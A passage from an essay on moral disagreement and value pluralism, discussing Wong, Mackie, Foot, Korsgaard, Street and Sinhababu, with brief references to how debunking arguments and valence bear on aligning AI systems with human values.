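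Each kind of morality also needs some of what the other emphasises. People who put rights first need enough sense of community to care about other people's rights. People who put relationships first still have to protect individuals, though they try to reconcile one person's interests with everyone else's. For example, the early Confucians Mencius and Xunzi expected ministers to tell a ruler frankly when he was wrong, but did not say that anyone should protect ministers from an angry ruler. Wong thinks this asks too much of ministers. He argues that Confucians today could accept a right to free speech because a whole society benefits when people can criticise the powerful.

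Someone who puts rights first would defend the same right as something owed to the speaker. The two would agree about the minister, but they might well disagree about a speaker who stirs up hatred between neighbours, because it is hard to see how his speech benefits the community.

### Moral ambivalence

Wong knows this conflict from experience. He grew up in Minneapolis as the son of Chinese immigrants, and his mother once told him that she didn't understand the American obsession with happiness. She thought it was most important to fulfil one's responsibilities, above all to one's family. He half agreed, but he also wanted to be free to pursue happiness.

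Moral ambivalence is Wong's term for becoming less sure that one's own moral view is uniquely right after seeing that an opposing view is reasonable. He thinks this is common and that pluralistic relativism explains it best. If two sides hold the same two values but rank them differently, and neither ranking is uniquely correct, a thoughtful person will often be drawn to the other side's ranking.

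Gowans doubts that ambivalence is common. Many people grant that their opponents are reasonable, but few lose confidence in their own position as a result. He suspects that people are more likely to feel ambivalent once they have accepted a theory like Wong's, in which case the feeling is poor evidence for the theory. He also thinks Wong doesn't need to appeal to ambivalence. Wong's central claim is that facts about human nature limit which moralities can work but don't single out one, and this can be true even if nobody feels ambivalent.

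People can also doubt their own moral views even if there is a single right answer. Wong compares moral intuitions with the axioms of Euclid's geometry, which seemed certain until mathematicians developed alternatives. But physicists could then investigate which geometry describes space, so the comparison supports humility more than pluralism. Wong accepts that studying other moral traditions might lead people to a single answer, though he doesn't expect it to.

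### Mackie's argument from relativity

In 1977, J. L. Mackie drew the more sceptical conclusion from moral disagreement that there are no objective values. His argument from relativity starts from how much moral codes vary between societies, periods and social classes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), he thought the best explanation was that the codes reflect different ways of life. For example, he thought people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the other way round. He found this more plausible than the idea that people perceive objective values, but mostly badly.

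The Chinese state farms give some support to Mackie's explanation, since the way of life there seems to have come before the values. But as the encyclopedia points out, his explanation is compatible with objective values. People might approve of monogamy because they grew up with it and also happen to be right. At most, the explanation removes one reason to believe in objective values, because we don't need them to account for what people think.

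A stronger version of the argument adds the premise that if there are moral facts people can discover, people should come to agree about them under good conditions, just as scientists tend to agree once they have enough evidence. Disagreement that persisted even under ideal conditions, which philosophers call radical disagreement, would then be evidence against such facts.

Wong and Mackie both deny that objective values exist. Mackie thinks ordinary moral claims are about objective values, so every claim that something is right or wrong is mistaken, including "slavery is wrong". Wong thinks moral claims can be true without objective values. On his view, "slavery is wrong" is true everywhere if no adequate morality permits slavery.

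### How realists explain disagreement

Moral realists, who believe in objective moral truths, reply that most disagreement has causes that don't threaten their view. One is factual error, as when two people disagree about the death penalty only because they have different beliefs about its effects. Another is self-interest. Wong himself notes that successful people may like to believe they owe their success to nobody else, and this belief affects their views about how a society should distribute wealth. Different circumstances can also make people seem to disagree when they don't. One society may accept polygamy and another condemn it because they apply the same basic principles under different conditions.

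Wong accepts that such explanations cover many cases but denies that they cover the conflict between relationships and rights. He complains that people who explain away other traditions seldom study them closely. Whether he is right depends partly on what people believe and want in actual disagreements, so the philosophers John Doris and Alexandra Plakias (2008) checked whether groups that disagree also differ in factual beliefs, self-interest or rationality. If the groups didn't, their disagreement would probably persist under ideal conditions.

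*Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology* (Fitzpatrick, 2014) describes an experiment that Doris and Plakias used in addition to the honour culture of the American South. Chinese students and American students of European descent read about a murder in a town with a history of ethnic violence. Unless the authorities punish someone immediately, people will riot and many will die. The authorities don't know who the murderer is, so they frame an innocent man. The American students tended to say this was wrong, while the Chinese students tended to say it was right and that the townspeople were responsible for the man's punishment.

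The two groups did not differ significantly on the facts, such as whether the innocent man would suffer and whether riots would cause suffering. Since the town was imaginary, neither group had anything to gain from its answer. So neither factual error nor self-interest explains this disagreement well. Fitzpatrick suggests that the Chinese students blamed the townspeople because they too cared about the innocent man's liberty. If so, both groups valued liberty and harmony but ranked them differently, as Wong would expect. However, the data were unpublished, and answers to a single story are a weak basis for conclusions about two moral traditions.

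In an older case, the philosopher Richard Brandt studied the Hopi people of the American Southwest in the 1950s. Hopi children sometimes tied a bird to a string and played with it so roughly that it died, and an informant told him that nobody objected. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain this, such as that animals feel no pain or that the birds would be rewarded in an afterlife, but the Hopi he spoke to believed neither. According to Doris and Stich (2005), in *Empirical Perspectives on Ethics*, he found that they considered animals closer to humans than the average white American did. He concluded that the two groups had different basic attitudes.

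The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams objects that an act takes much of its meaning from its culture, so the Hopi and their critics may not be judging the same thing. Doris and his co-authors reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* that outsiders who can't understand a culture well enough to find disagreement can't find agreement either. They also cite a study from Chiapas, Mexico, in which rural Mayans judged causing a harm to be no worse than letting it happen, while Mayans in a nearby urban area judged causing it to be substantially worse.

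Fitzpatrick's main objection is that people's moral judgments are mostly quick intuitions. Many realists think that moral inquiry requires reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit together. Nothing suggests that the students had done this before they answered, so the experiment can't show that they would still disagree afterwards. This is a good objection, but realists haven't shown that reflection would produce agreement either. Brian Leiter points out that moral philosophers have reflected more than anyone and still disagree. Derek Parfit thought it was too early to draw conclusions from this, because people have pursued moral philosophy independently of religion for only a short time. Some realists deny that disagreement undermines their view at all, including David Enoch in *How Is Moral Disagreement a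 Problem for Realism?*

Even lasting disagreement would not prove Wong's conclusion, because one side could still be wrong. He also has to show that both sides meet every constraint on an adequate morality, and that nothing else could make only one of them correct.

### Why a morality's function should bind anyone

A bridge that collapses is a bad bridge, but someone who never wants to cross the river has no reason to care. Suppose Ben finds that he can accept his neighbours' favours without returning any, and no one will notice. He agrees that reciprocity helps people cooperate, but asks why he should practise it.

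Wong (2006) argues in *Moral Reasons* that a person can have a moral reason to return a favour even if nothing he wants would lead him to do so. But such reasons would not exist if human beings in general couldn't respond to them, because morality could not then fulfil its function. In *Constructing Normative Objectivity in Ethics* (2007), he adds that learning moral reasons shapes what people want. A child who learns that someone's pain is a reason to help may come to feel the pain as a call for help.

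This explains why most people feel bound by a morality that works. Wong grants, though, that reason alone doesn't require any particular person to care about moral reasons. If Ben's upbringing failed to make him care, his neighbours can truthfully tell him that he ought to repay them, but they can't show that he is irrational. Wong's view allows them to say that Ben has a reason to repay them, which is harder for philosophers such as Sharon Street, who ground a person's reasons in what that person already values. But the fact that reciprocity serves cooperation gives Ben a reason only if he ought to support cooperation, which is the question he was asking.

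### Whether the constraints already contain values

Wong wants the constraints to follow from what any morality has to do, not from the values of modern liberals. Machuca wonders whether accommodation is really a local value of Wong's own group. Wong answers that cooperation would come under impossible pressure if it always depended on strict agreement. That is true, but it doesn't support a constraint as strong as his. According to Sullivan (2016), in *Moral Relativism and Chinese Philosophy*, the accommodation constraint requires a commitment to "noncoercive and constructive relations" with people whose ethical beliefs conflict with one's own. A society that tolerated most disagreements but drove out one small sect might still cooperate very well.

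The requirement that a morality be justifiable to the people it governs raises the same difficulty. Societies have cooperated for centuries while most of their members held false beliefs about women. Wong replies that morality developed as a distinctive way of cooperating that people can accept without coercion or deception. But a ruler could agree that people need to cooperate and still prefer a morality that depends on deceiving them. To reject that morality, Wong has to count willing and informed acceptance as part of morality's purpose. Many people would agree with him, but he is then relying on a value as well as on facts about human nature.

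Reciprocity seems more neutral, because it rests mainly on the claim that people are partly self-interested. But Gowans points out that Mahayana Buddhists dispute what this shows about human nature. They hold that everyone can become a bodhisattva, someone who seeks enlightenment for the sake of all beings, and that meditation can overcome self-interest entirely, though they admit this is very difficult. A morality for people who haven't yet managed it would still need reciprocity, so the Buddhist ideal challenges Wong's constraint more in principle than in practice.

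### One morality or several

A universalist, who believes in a single true morality, might accept all the constraints and explain the remaining diversity as different applications of the same principles. Perhaps families everywhere ought to respect one another, and this requires leaving each other's letters unopened in Minneapolis but not in Beijing. Wong replies that general principles leave too much open to guide action, so a group also needs its own ranking of values. For example, the mother and daughter in the film live in the same house and could both agree that families should respect one another, but this doesn't tell them whether the mother may open the next letter. A universalist can say that either answer is permissible, but then the disagreement with Wong is fairly small, because both accept that universal principles don't settle the matter.

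Letting a group's norms determine what is morally true creates another problem. Gowans imagines a few Confucian families in the United States who think that their country gives too much weight to the individual. If the larger society's norms determine what is true, the families seem to be wrong merely because they are outnumbered. Wong could answer that they also belong to the Confucian tradition and are right by its norms. But then they belong to two groups with conflicting norms, and he hasn't explained which norms count. If the answer depends on each person's own mixture of groups, there could be nearly as many true moralities as people, which Gowans thinks Wong plainly wants to avoid.

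Wong told Marshall that people absorb several moral influences and make sense of them in their own ways, which is why every morality needs accommodation. This helps explain how people who disagree can live together, but it doesn't show whose judgment is true. That limit matters because most differences in values are between people in the same country.

### Criticising an adequate but harsh morality

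In his 2023 book, Wong discusses the practical consequences of his view using two difficult cases, female genital cutting and abortion. An invented case is easier to check against each constraint. Suppose that a community expects daughters to marry whomever their parents choose, and disowns those who refuse. Its members return favours, make no false claims about women's abilities and stay on good terms with neighbours who live differently. Daughters grow up with loving parents and enough self-esteem to make plans within these limits. The four constraints don't seem to exclude this morality.

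An outsider who objects to the custom can still look for false beliefs behind it, such as a belief that marriages for love always fail. She can also support members of the community who want to change it, since Wong thinks cultures are like conversations in which people contest the dominant view. In China, for instance, Daoists answered the Confucian ideal of family harmony by pointing out how suffocating social life can be. Finally, she can offer her own way of life as something to learn from. Wong thinks people who recognise the worth of other moralities should often revise their own.

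She can even say that the custom is wrong by her own morality. But if the custom meets every constraint, she can't say, under Wong's theory, that the parents are mistaken about what they owe their daughters. To say so, she would need a further constraint, such as a rule that adults may choose whom they marry. She would then have to show that people can't cooperate or flourish without that rule, and a married couple in the community who are happy with their parents' choice would be evidence against that claim.

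## Arguments from human life and agency to what people ought to value

The outsider could call the parents mistaken only by a standard that applies to them regardless of what their community accepts. The British philosopher Philippa Foot thought the way human beings live provides such a standard.

### Natural goodness

Foot, who also introduced the trolley problem, begins with plants and animals. As *Foot's Grammar of Goodness* explains, she holds that living things have a kind of goodness that depends on how an individual relates to the "life form" of its species. One of her examples is a wolf that shares the pack's food without helping to catch it. The inference goes roughly like this:

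1. Wolves live by hunting in packs.
2. A pack can hunt only if its members take part.
3. This wolf eats what the others catch but never hunts.
4. So this wolf is defective.

The first premise describes how the species lives, which may differ from what happens to most of its members. Most tadpoles die young, but it is still true that tadpoles turn into frogs. Foot also judges an individual only by traits that play a part in the life of its species, so an odd patch of fur doesn't make a wolf defective.

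Foot then argues that moral goodness is a special case of natural goodness. People live by making plans together, which they can do only if they can rely on each other's promises, so someone who breaks his promises whenever it suits him has a natural defect. Foot locates this defect in his will. She thinks we judge someone as a person by how he chooses and acts, so a blind man has defective eyes but is not a worse person for it. If the inference works, Foot has bridged the is-ought gap, since the facts about how a species lives set a standard for its members.

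An obvious objection is that natural selection favours whatever spreads genes, whether or not it makes for a good life. Male lions that take over a pride often kill the cubs, and the mothers are then soon ready to mate again. Judged by how lions live, a male that spared the cubs would seem defective. If some of our ancestors spread their genes by raiding their neighbours, a peaceful man might be defective in the same way.

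Foot's defenders reply that when she asks what a trait is for, she means the part it plays in the life of the species, not the evolutionary reason it spread. In plants and animals that part concerns survival and reproduction, but a good human life also includes things like reasoning about what to do. A woman who chooses not to have children may therefore live very well by Foot's standard, and a man who fathers dozens by deceit may live badly.

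This reply is fair, but if biology can't refute Foot's account of a good human life, it can't supply that account either. Our species passes on genes and also has a characteristic way of life, and Foot needs a reason to judge us by the way of life. Some of her defenders say that people understand it by living it, but people who live it disagree about what it requires. The philosopher Schwartz (2017), not the psychologist who devised the circle of values, argues that nobody can give a reasonably full account of human nature, and that Foot's theory therefore can't provide a useful framework for moral disputes.

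That seems too harsh about promises, since it is hard to imagine people living together without any. It is more convincing about the daughters whose parents choose their husbands, since people have lived and raised children both with and without that custom.

Unlike a wolf, Ben can ask why he should care about being a good member of his species. Foot herself found this question difficult. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), she changed her mind about whether moral judgments necessarily give people reasons to act.

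### Korsgaard's argument from reflection

Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, starts from Ben's ability to ask such questions. She thinks that other animals simply act on their desires, whereas people can notice a desire, step back from it and ask whether to act on it. From this ability she tries to show that everyone has to value humanity:

1. People can step back from their desires and ask whether to act on them.
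2. Someone who does this needs a reason to go ahead. A desire gives her one only if she endorses it on reflection.
3. To decide which desires to endorse, she needs a practical identity, which is "a description under which you value yourself", such as being a nurse, a Catholic or someone's friend.
4. She could give up most of these identities. But she has to have some practical identity, because without one she would have no reasons and could not act.
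5. She needs one because she is human, which here means a reflective animal. So if she treats any identity as a source of reasons, she must value her own humanity.
6. Reasons are not private. So if she values her own humanity, she must value everyone's.

The first four steps allow for much value diversity. Korsgaard thinks people have obligations because some actions would violate an identity they can't bear to lose, as when someone says "I couldn't live with myself if I did that." These identities have varied between societies. Someone who thinks of himself as a soul before God must avoid sin, while someone whose identity is his reputation in a small community must avoid dishonour. Korsgaard thinks the modern idea of moral wrongness belongs to people who identify with humanity as a whole, and that it dates from the Enlightenment.

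The fifth step is meant to limit this relativism. Korsgaard takes it from Immanuel Kant, who noticed that people take things to be important because those things are important to them. He concluded that they must take themselves to be important. In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard acknowledges that readers have doubted several parts of the argument, including the idea that the source of a value must itself be valuable. For example, a government's decree can make a piece of paper worth $10 without being worth $10 itself.

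A nurse might also say that her work matters because her patients do, and that her own humanity has nothing to do with it. Korsgaard would ask what makes the patients matter. If the nurse answers that they matter whatever anyone thinks, she is appealing to the kind of independent value that Korsgaard rejects earlier in the lectures. The fifth step is therefore much more persuasive to people who already agree that no such values exist.

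Korsgaard uses similar reasoning against communitarians, who say that people need ties to particular communities and traditions. Anyone who argues this is arguing on behalf of all human beings, and so already cares about more than their own community. Her argument works against a philosopher who defends community in general, but not against a grandmother who wants her family nearby and has no opinion about what human beings need.

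### From one's own humanity to everyone's

The sixth step is the most disputed. Suppose Ana and Ben want to rent the same flat. Ana can consistently grant that Ben's humanity makes his desires reasons for him, just as hers makes her desires reasons for her, and still see no reason to help him get the flat. Korsgaard accepts that consistency doesn't force people to share each other's reasons. She adds that if it did, it would show only that Ana owes it to herself to respect Ben, not that she owes it to him.

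Korsgaard's own argument compares reasons with the meanings of words. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that nobody could have a language that no one else could understand. If Ana used "S" for a sensation that only she could ever identify, she would be right to call something "S" whenever it seemed right to her. She could never make a mistake, so the word would have no meaning. Korsgaard thinks that reasons also require the possibility of a mistake, because a person can fail to do what she has told herself to do. She concludes that any way Ana can bind herself must also be a way she could bind someone else.

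She supports this with everyday examples. It is almost impossible to hear words in a language you know as mere noise. If someone calls your name and you walk on, you are ignoring her, and you will probably want to give an excuse. When a student and a teacher look for a time to meet, they seem to make one decision together rather than two that happen to match. If you are tormenting a stranger who asks how you would like it if someone did that to you, you realise that you would resent it. You would think the other person had an obligation to stop, simply because you are a person. The stranger is a person too, so you have the same obligation. Korsgaard extends the argument to animals, because an animal's cries aren't mere noise either. She can therefore include the hens that bargaining theory leaves out.

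These examples describe well how people treat each other, but they don't close the gap. Korsgaard herself says that Wittgenstein's argument rules out only a language that nobody else could learn, not a personal language. By the same reasoning, Ben must be able to understand Ana's reasons, but he needn't adopt them. In a game of chess, Ana can see that Ben has a reason to take her queen, but this gives her no reason to let him. The question about the stranger works only on someone who would claim a right to better treatment. A tormentor who would dislike being tormented, but wouldn't think that anyone owed it to him to stop, is not being inconsistent. Korsgaard replies that nobody thinks like this. She may be right, but that would be a fact about human psychology, not a requirement of acting for reasons.

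Even if the argument succeeded, it would also leave many differences in values in place. Korsgaard says little about what people's obligations are, and she allows that obligations to humanity can conflict with obligations to a family or a nation without always overriding them. Ana and her parents can all value humanity and still disagree about whether she should join the family firm or become a sculptor.

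### The shmagency objection

Korsgaard is a constitutivist, someone who derives standards for action from what it is to be an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* calls views like hers the most ambitious form of constructivism, because the resulting obligations are supposed to bind every rational being. In *Agency, shmagency*, Enoch (2006) objects that a standard can be part of an activity without giving anyone a reason to take part in it. For example, someone who doesn't care about checkmate isn't really playing chess, but he may have no reason to play.

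Enoch imagines a "shmagent", who is almost exactly like an agent but lacks whatever aim is supposed to make someone an agent. In Korsgaard's later work, this aim is to make oneself into a unified person. The shmagent can agree that he isn't an agent and that his movements aren't actions, and still ask why he should be an agent. The constitutivist must then give him a reason. If that reason comes from somewhere other than agency, agency isn't the source of all reasons.

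The usual reply is that nobody can stop being an agent the way someone can stop playing chess. Even asking why one should be an agent is asking for a reason, which only agents do. This makes the shmagent hard to imagine, but it doesn't show that he is wrong to be indifferent. A prisoner whose guards make him play chess every day can't leave the game, but he may still have no reason to care whether he wins. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) also questions whether the standards of agency get their authority from being inescapable, although it argues that philosophers have considerably overestimated Enoch's objection.

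*Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* offers a better reply. It argues that agents can have reasons because they are agents, even if nothing gives them a reason to be agents. A father has reasons to feed his daughter even if he had no good reason to become a father. If this is right, Enoch's question doesn't refute constitutivism.

However, constitutivists still have to show that morality is among the standards of agency. Plausibly, nobody can act without treating something as a reason, but a burglar meets that standard when he treats the owner's holiday as a reason to break in this week. If he fails some other standard, such as valuing everyone's humanity, then people can evidently fail that standard and still act.

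### Reasons that depend on what a person already values

Sharon Street concludes that agency alone commits people to very little. She and Korsgaard are both constructivists, meaning they think facts about reasons depend on the point of view of someone who values things. Street's *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?* (2010) presents this as a distinct view of what values are, not just a method for reaching moral conclusions. As Walden explains, Kantian constructivists like Korsgaard think that some duties follow from every such point of view. Humean constructivists like Street think that what a person has reason to do depends on the particular values she starts with.

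A person can still be wrong about her reasons. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) gives the example of a man who thinks he should treat outsiders worse than members of his own group, and who is mistaken if he would give up this judgment in reflective equilibrium. Suppose Ben doesn't want to hire immigrants, but he also thinks that nobody should lose a job because of where he was born. If that belief matters more to him, he has a reason to hire them even if he doesn't realise it. Carl doesn't want to hire immigrants either, but nothing he values conflicts with this. On Street's view he isn't mistaken, and he may have no reason to hire them.

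Philosophers press this point with Allan Gibbard's example of an ideally coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, who wants above all to torture people. He has all the facts, he has thought everything through, and none of his other values gives him a reason to stop. Street has to accept that this Caligula has reason to torture people. Many philosophers think this is enough to refute her view.

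*Objectivity and Truth* (2010) summarises her replies. Real people almost never have perfectly consistent values, so the actual Caligula probably had plenty of reasons to stop torturing people. If we imagined a perfectly consistent Caligula in full detail, he would be so unlike us that his reasons might seem less shocking. Even if he has a reason to torture, everyone else can have excellent reasons to stop him.

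The last reply is important because Street's view doesn't imply that others must respect Caligula's reasons, though people sometimes assume that they must. The other two replies are weaker because they make the case seem remote, when less exotic people raise the same problem. A man who grew up in a feuding village could have quite consistent values and still want to kill an enemy's innocent cousin. Similarly, on Street's view, someone who walks past a drowning child and feels no concern would have no reason to save her, unless something else he values gives him one.

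Street has looked for a way to reach such people. According to The Bates Student's *Street Explains the Difference Between "Me" and "Not Me"*, she drew in a talk on meditative traditions in which the separation between oneself and others is thin. If people come to recognise themselves in others, their self-concern might extend to others without any objective values. This would replace Korsgaard's sixth step, but it would depend on a change in how people see themselves, which logic can't force on anyone.

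Starting values also don't vary at random. Maclure defends a version of Humean constructivism in which shared history, as well as human evolution, shapes people's starting values. People who grew up under the same laws and stories may therefore have enough in common to argue productively, even if they couldn't persuade the coherent Caligula.

### The Darwinian dilemma

Street also argues against moral realism, starting from the claim that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Nearly everyone thinks that survival is worth pursuing, that parents owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that people should return favors. People who thought the opposite would have left few descendants.

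Street thinks that people inherit simpler tendencies, such as a pull towards feeding their young, rather than moral judgments themselves. These tendencies influence the judgments they later make. Here she agrees with Turner about what genes can specify. If people had evolved like lions, she suggests, mothers might not resent a man who had killed their children. If they had evolved like ants, they might value their own lives only for their use to the community. She also thinks that genes explain little of the variation in the moral judgments people accept. The twin studies suggest that they explain more, but her argument is about tendencies that nearly everyone shares.

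Realists have to say how natural selection is related to the moral truth. If they say there is no relation, then evolution has pushed people's values in directions unrelated to what is really good. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides set the boat's course. The boat could end up there, but only by luck. Most of our values would then probably be wrong, which few realists want to accept.

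Realists about value might answthat people can use reason to correct any distortion evolution introduced into their values. Street replies that people can assess a value only by comparing it with other values they hold. If evolution distorted all of them, people would be checking distorted values against other distorted values.

The other option is to say that natural selection helped people see the moral truth, because seeing it helped them survive. Street calls this the tracking account. She prefers the adaptive link account, on which certain judgments spread because they led people to act in ways that left more descendants, whether or not the judgments were true. She compares a judgment's role in this to that of the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface. The two accounts explain some common attitudes differently:

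| Attitude | Tracking account | Adaptive link account |
|---|---|---|
| Parents should care for their children | It is true, and seeing this helped people reproduce | Parents who thought so looked after their children, and more of the children survived |
| Outsiders deserve less help than one's own group | No good explanation, if the judgment is false | People who thought so mostly helped relatives and those likely to return the favour |
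| Hardly anyone thinks that a thing's being purple is a reason to scream at it | It is not true | Screaming at purple things would have been useless |

Street argues that the adaptive link account is simpler, because it doesn't need moral truths, and clearer, because it is obvious how feeding children leads to more descendants. Seeing a fire helps an animal survive because the fire could burn it. It is much less obvious how seeing an independent moral truth would help, since such a truth can't physically affect the animal.

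Some realists defend one side of the dilemma or the other. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the tracking account all fail. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can accept one side of the dilemma if a particular moral claim is true and the other if it is false. He concludes that the dilemma adds nothing to the doubts realists already faced about moral knowledge.

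A realist can make a similar point about survival. If survival is good, evolution led people to a true belief by making them want to survive, even though the truth of the belief played no part. Street could object that this assumes the sort of value whose origin is in question. But she also says that nobody can assess values without relying on other values, so it is hard to see how realists could answer her without assuming some. The dilemma makes realism less attractive, but it doesn't refute a realist who is more confident in the value of survival than in Street's premises.

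### What evolutionary origins can justify

Arguments of this kind are called debunking arguments. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain them with a story adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Dale and Saad argue that anyone trying to give AI systems human values has to consider such arguments.

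Some debunking arguments apply to all moral values, as Street's does if realism is true. Others are selective, and Dale and Saad mention two: one targets the desire for retribution, and the other targets self-interest but is supposed to leave universal benevolence intact. Anyone making a selective argument has to show that evolution explains the value being debunked but not the value being kept. For instance, if people can extend a concern for relatives to strangers by reasoning, a defender of benevolence has to explain why that reasoning is trustworthy even though it began with an evolved concern.

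The evolutionary origin of a value is a poor argument for holding it. Hamilton's rule may explain why people favour their relatives, and a similar history probably explains why they distrust outsiders. Most people who approve of the first tendency want to resist the second. They can't choose between the two by pointing to natural selection, since it favoured both.

On Street's view, a value's evolutionary origin doesn't by itself count for or against it. Ana's love for her daughter gives her reasons because she has it and would keep it on reflection.

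Street says that any good causal explanation of our values, Darwinian or not, would raise her dilemma for realists if it covered enough of those values. Rice farming, for example, seems to have made people on one Chinese state farm more loyal to their friends. If the farmers believe that loyalty is an independent moral truth, they need to explain why growing rice would help them see it. Explanations from local conditions therefore challenge realism too, and like explanations from natural selection, they can't justify the values they explain.

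### Three views of a feud

Foot, Korsgaard and Street would treat the same moral disagreement differently. Suppose a man in a mountain village feels obliged to kill his brother's murderer. His sister, who lives in the city, thinks he should leave it to the courts.

| | Verdict on the brother and sister | What their disagreement is |
|---|---|---|
| **Foot** | If people can't live well together while they feud, his will is defective | A defect in one of them |
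| **Korsgaard** | Each has an identity that gives rise to obligations, but both must value the murderer's humanity | Surface variation over a common core |
| **Street** | Each may have reason to do as he or she thinks right, if their values survive reflection | Possibly bedrock |

Foot's verdict on the brother depends on his circumstances. Where no court exists, the threat of revenge may be all that protects a family, so the brother may be doing what human life requires there. Foot can therefore accept some value diversity as different ways of meeting the same need. To call the brother defective, she has to show that people in his village would live better without feuds.

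People can accept the common core in Korsgaard's view and still disagree about whether to kill a murderer. Kant thought that people should value humanity in everyone, but he also thought that justice required executing murderers. The brother could say that killing the murderer treats him as responsible for what he did. His sister would probably find it easier to argue against killing the murderer's innocent cousin.

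Street's view doesn't imply that the brother and sister disagree in their most basic values. They grew up together and may share most of their values, so with enough thought one of them might well change their mind. But if he has thought it through and still wants revenge, his sister can't truthfully tell him that he is overlooking a reason he already has. She can still try to change what he cares about, or call the police.

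## Whether pleasure and pain are the common source of values

On Street's view, if the brother in the mountain village still wants revenge after thinking it through, his sister may be unable to name a reason he has overlooked. A hedonist would point to the pain he is about to cause. Hedonists hold that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself, whoever feels them. They use both words broadly, so joy counts as pleasure and grief as pain. Nearly everyone can feel both, so hedonism offers a shared basis for values, however much people's customs differ.

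Psychologists call the felt pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience its valence. Valence could be the source of values in two ways. People might develop all their values from it, which would help explain those values. Or it might be the only thing people have good reason to value for its own sake, which would justify some values and discredit others.

### A simple structure with varied content

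The AI safety researcher Gordon Worley makes the first claim in a message that Turchin and Denkenberger quote. He says that values arise from self-aware experience and have "a simple, universal structure", and that their content within this structure is rich in detail. He adds that people's behavior can't fully reveal their values, and that people may not have access to all of their own values.

Worley describes the structure in *Values, Valence, and Alignment*. He thinks the brain contains many systems that each try to keep something near a target, much as a thermostat does, and that use valence to signal how things are going. The brain combines the signals into one verdict on a situation, and what people call their values are their experience of this process. Worley leaves open how the brain combines the signals. If it simply adds them, the verdict on a situation *x* is:

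> *V*(*x*) = *v*₁(*x*) + *v*₂(*x*) + … + *v*ₙ(*x*)

Each *v* is the signal from one system, given how the person perceives the situation. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a free evening alone. Ana's need for rest contributes +3 and her need for company −1, for a total of +2. Ben's needs contribute +1 and −4, for a total of −3. Ana stays at home, and Ben phones a friend. They have the same structure, but the content differs because their signals differ.

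The formula shows where Ana and Ben differ, but not why Ben has a stronger need for company. In *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* (2020), Worley sets aside research on what people value and why, because he wants a structure that could describe any values. Such a structure may be useful for building AI systems that respect people's values, but it doesn't help to explain those values.

Worley gets much of his evidence from the philosopher Peter Carruthers. The painkiller Tylenol dulls grief and pleasure as well as physical pain, which suggests that the brain processes all three in a similar way. People also seem to use valence as a common scale for comparing very different options, such as a holiday and a new kitchen. Carruthers concludes that valence represents value, so that an unpleasant feeling is a perception of something as bad. Worley thinks Carruthers's view explains something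 simple in terms of something more complicated. He calls his argument a sketch and his model a bet on what neuroscientists will find.

One reader of the research agenda accepted that the brain may well use a single currency, but denied that this makes the currency what people mean by values. The objection is convincing, because a shopper who pays for bread and a wedding ring from the same account still wants the bread and the ring, not money.

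### Disagreement as a premise

The philosopher Neil Sinhababu makes the second, stronger claim. As Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, presents it, the case begins with an argument for doubting all moral beliefs and then makes one exception:

1. When people disagree about a moral question, at least one of them is wrong.
2. People disagree widely about basic moral questions.
3. So moral error is widespread.
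4. Where error is widespread, people should keep only beliefs that come from a reliable process.
5. Intuition and emotion produced most of the errors, so they are not reliable about morality.
6. Introspection, which means attending to what an experience is like, is reliable, and through it people learn that pleasure is good.
7. So people should believe that pleasure is good, along with whatever follows from that, and suspend judgment on every other moral claim.

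To show how deep disagreement goes, Sinhababu retells a scene from the *Odyssey*. After Odysseus has killed his wife's suitors, his son Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with the suitors. Nobody in the poem thinks the women worth avenging, and their deaths are a minor event in a happy ending. Sinhababu also uses the example of genocide, pointing out in a later essay, *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, that the God of the Old Testament commands it and that many societies have committed it proudly.

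Sinhababu doesn't think that mistakes about facts explain most such disagreement. People who already believe that men should rule over women, for instance, will readily believe that women are less rational. Sinhababu would probably suspect that O'Connor, the lawyer who defended slavery with false claims about black people, believed those claims because he already approved of slavery. Wong, by contrast, faults such a defence for its false claims.

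Sinhababu doesn't trust universal agreement either. Perhaps all cultures teach that people should provide for their elderly parents, but that may be because parents have a lot of influence over what children learn.

Sinhababu argues that we can still trust introspection because people can check it on other subjects. Someone who looks at a lemon can tell that her experience of yellow is bright, and someone who enjoys a massage can tell in the same way that the experience is good. He compares this to Galileo's reasoning that his telescope could be trusted about Jupiter's moons because it was accurate about distant things on earth. In *The Reliable Route from Nonmoral Evidence to Moral Conclusions*, Sinhababu (2022) defends the general method of judging a moral belief by how often the process behind it produces true beliefs.

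Schwartz and Curry treat value diversity as something to explain, whereas Sinhababu's argument depends on it. The more people disagree, the stronger his case against every value except pleasure.

But the argument has little force for anyone who rejects the first step. Wong thinks both sides of a moral disagreement can be right, and so does Street in some cases. Sinhababu says he can't do justice to views like theirs and assumes they are mistaken. He also admits he can't say exactly how much disagreement the argument requires. There may be less disagreement than his examples imply, since the surveys found broad agreement on value priorities and societies in the records almost never condemned Curry's seven rules.

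The sixth step has a further problem, because people disagree about pleasure too. Some ascetics think bodily pleasure is bad. Sinhababu attributes such views to disgust or guilt, which he has already called unreliable. He may be right about someone raised to be ashamed of sex, but his explanation doesn't cover a person who attends calmly to a pleasant taste and finds only that it is pleasant and that she wants more. She and Sinhababu are both introspecting, and if disagreement counts against intuition, their disagreement should count at least a little against introspection.

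### Goodness as a feeling

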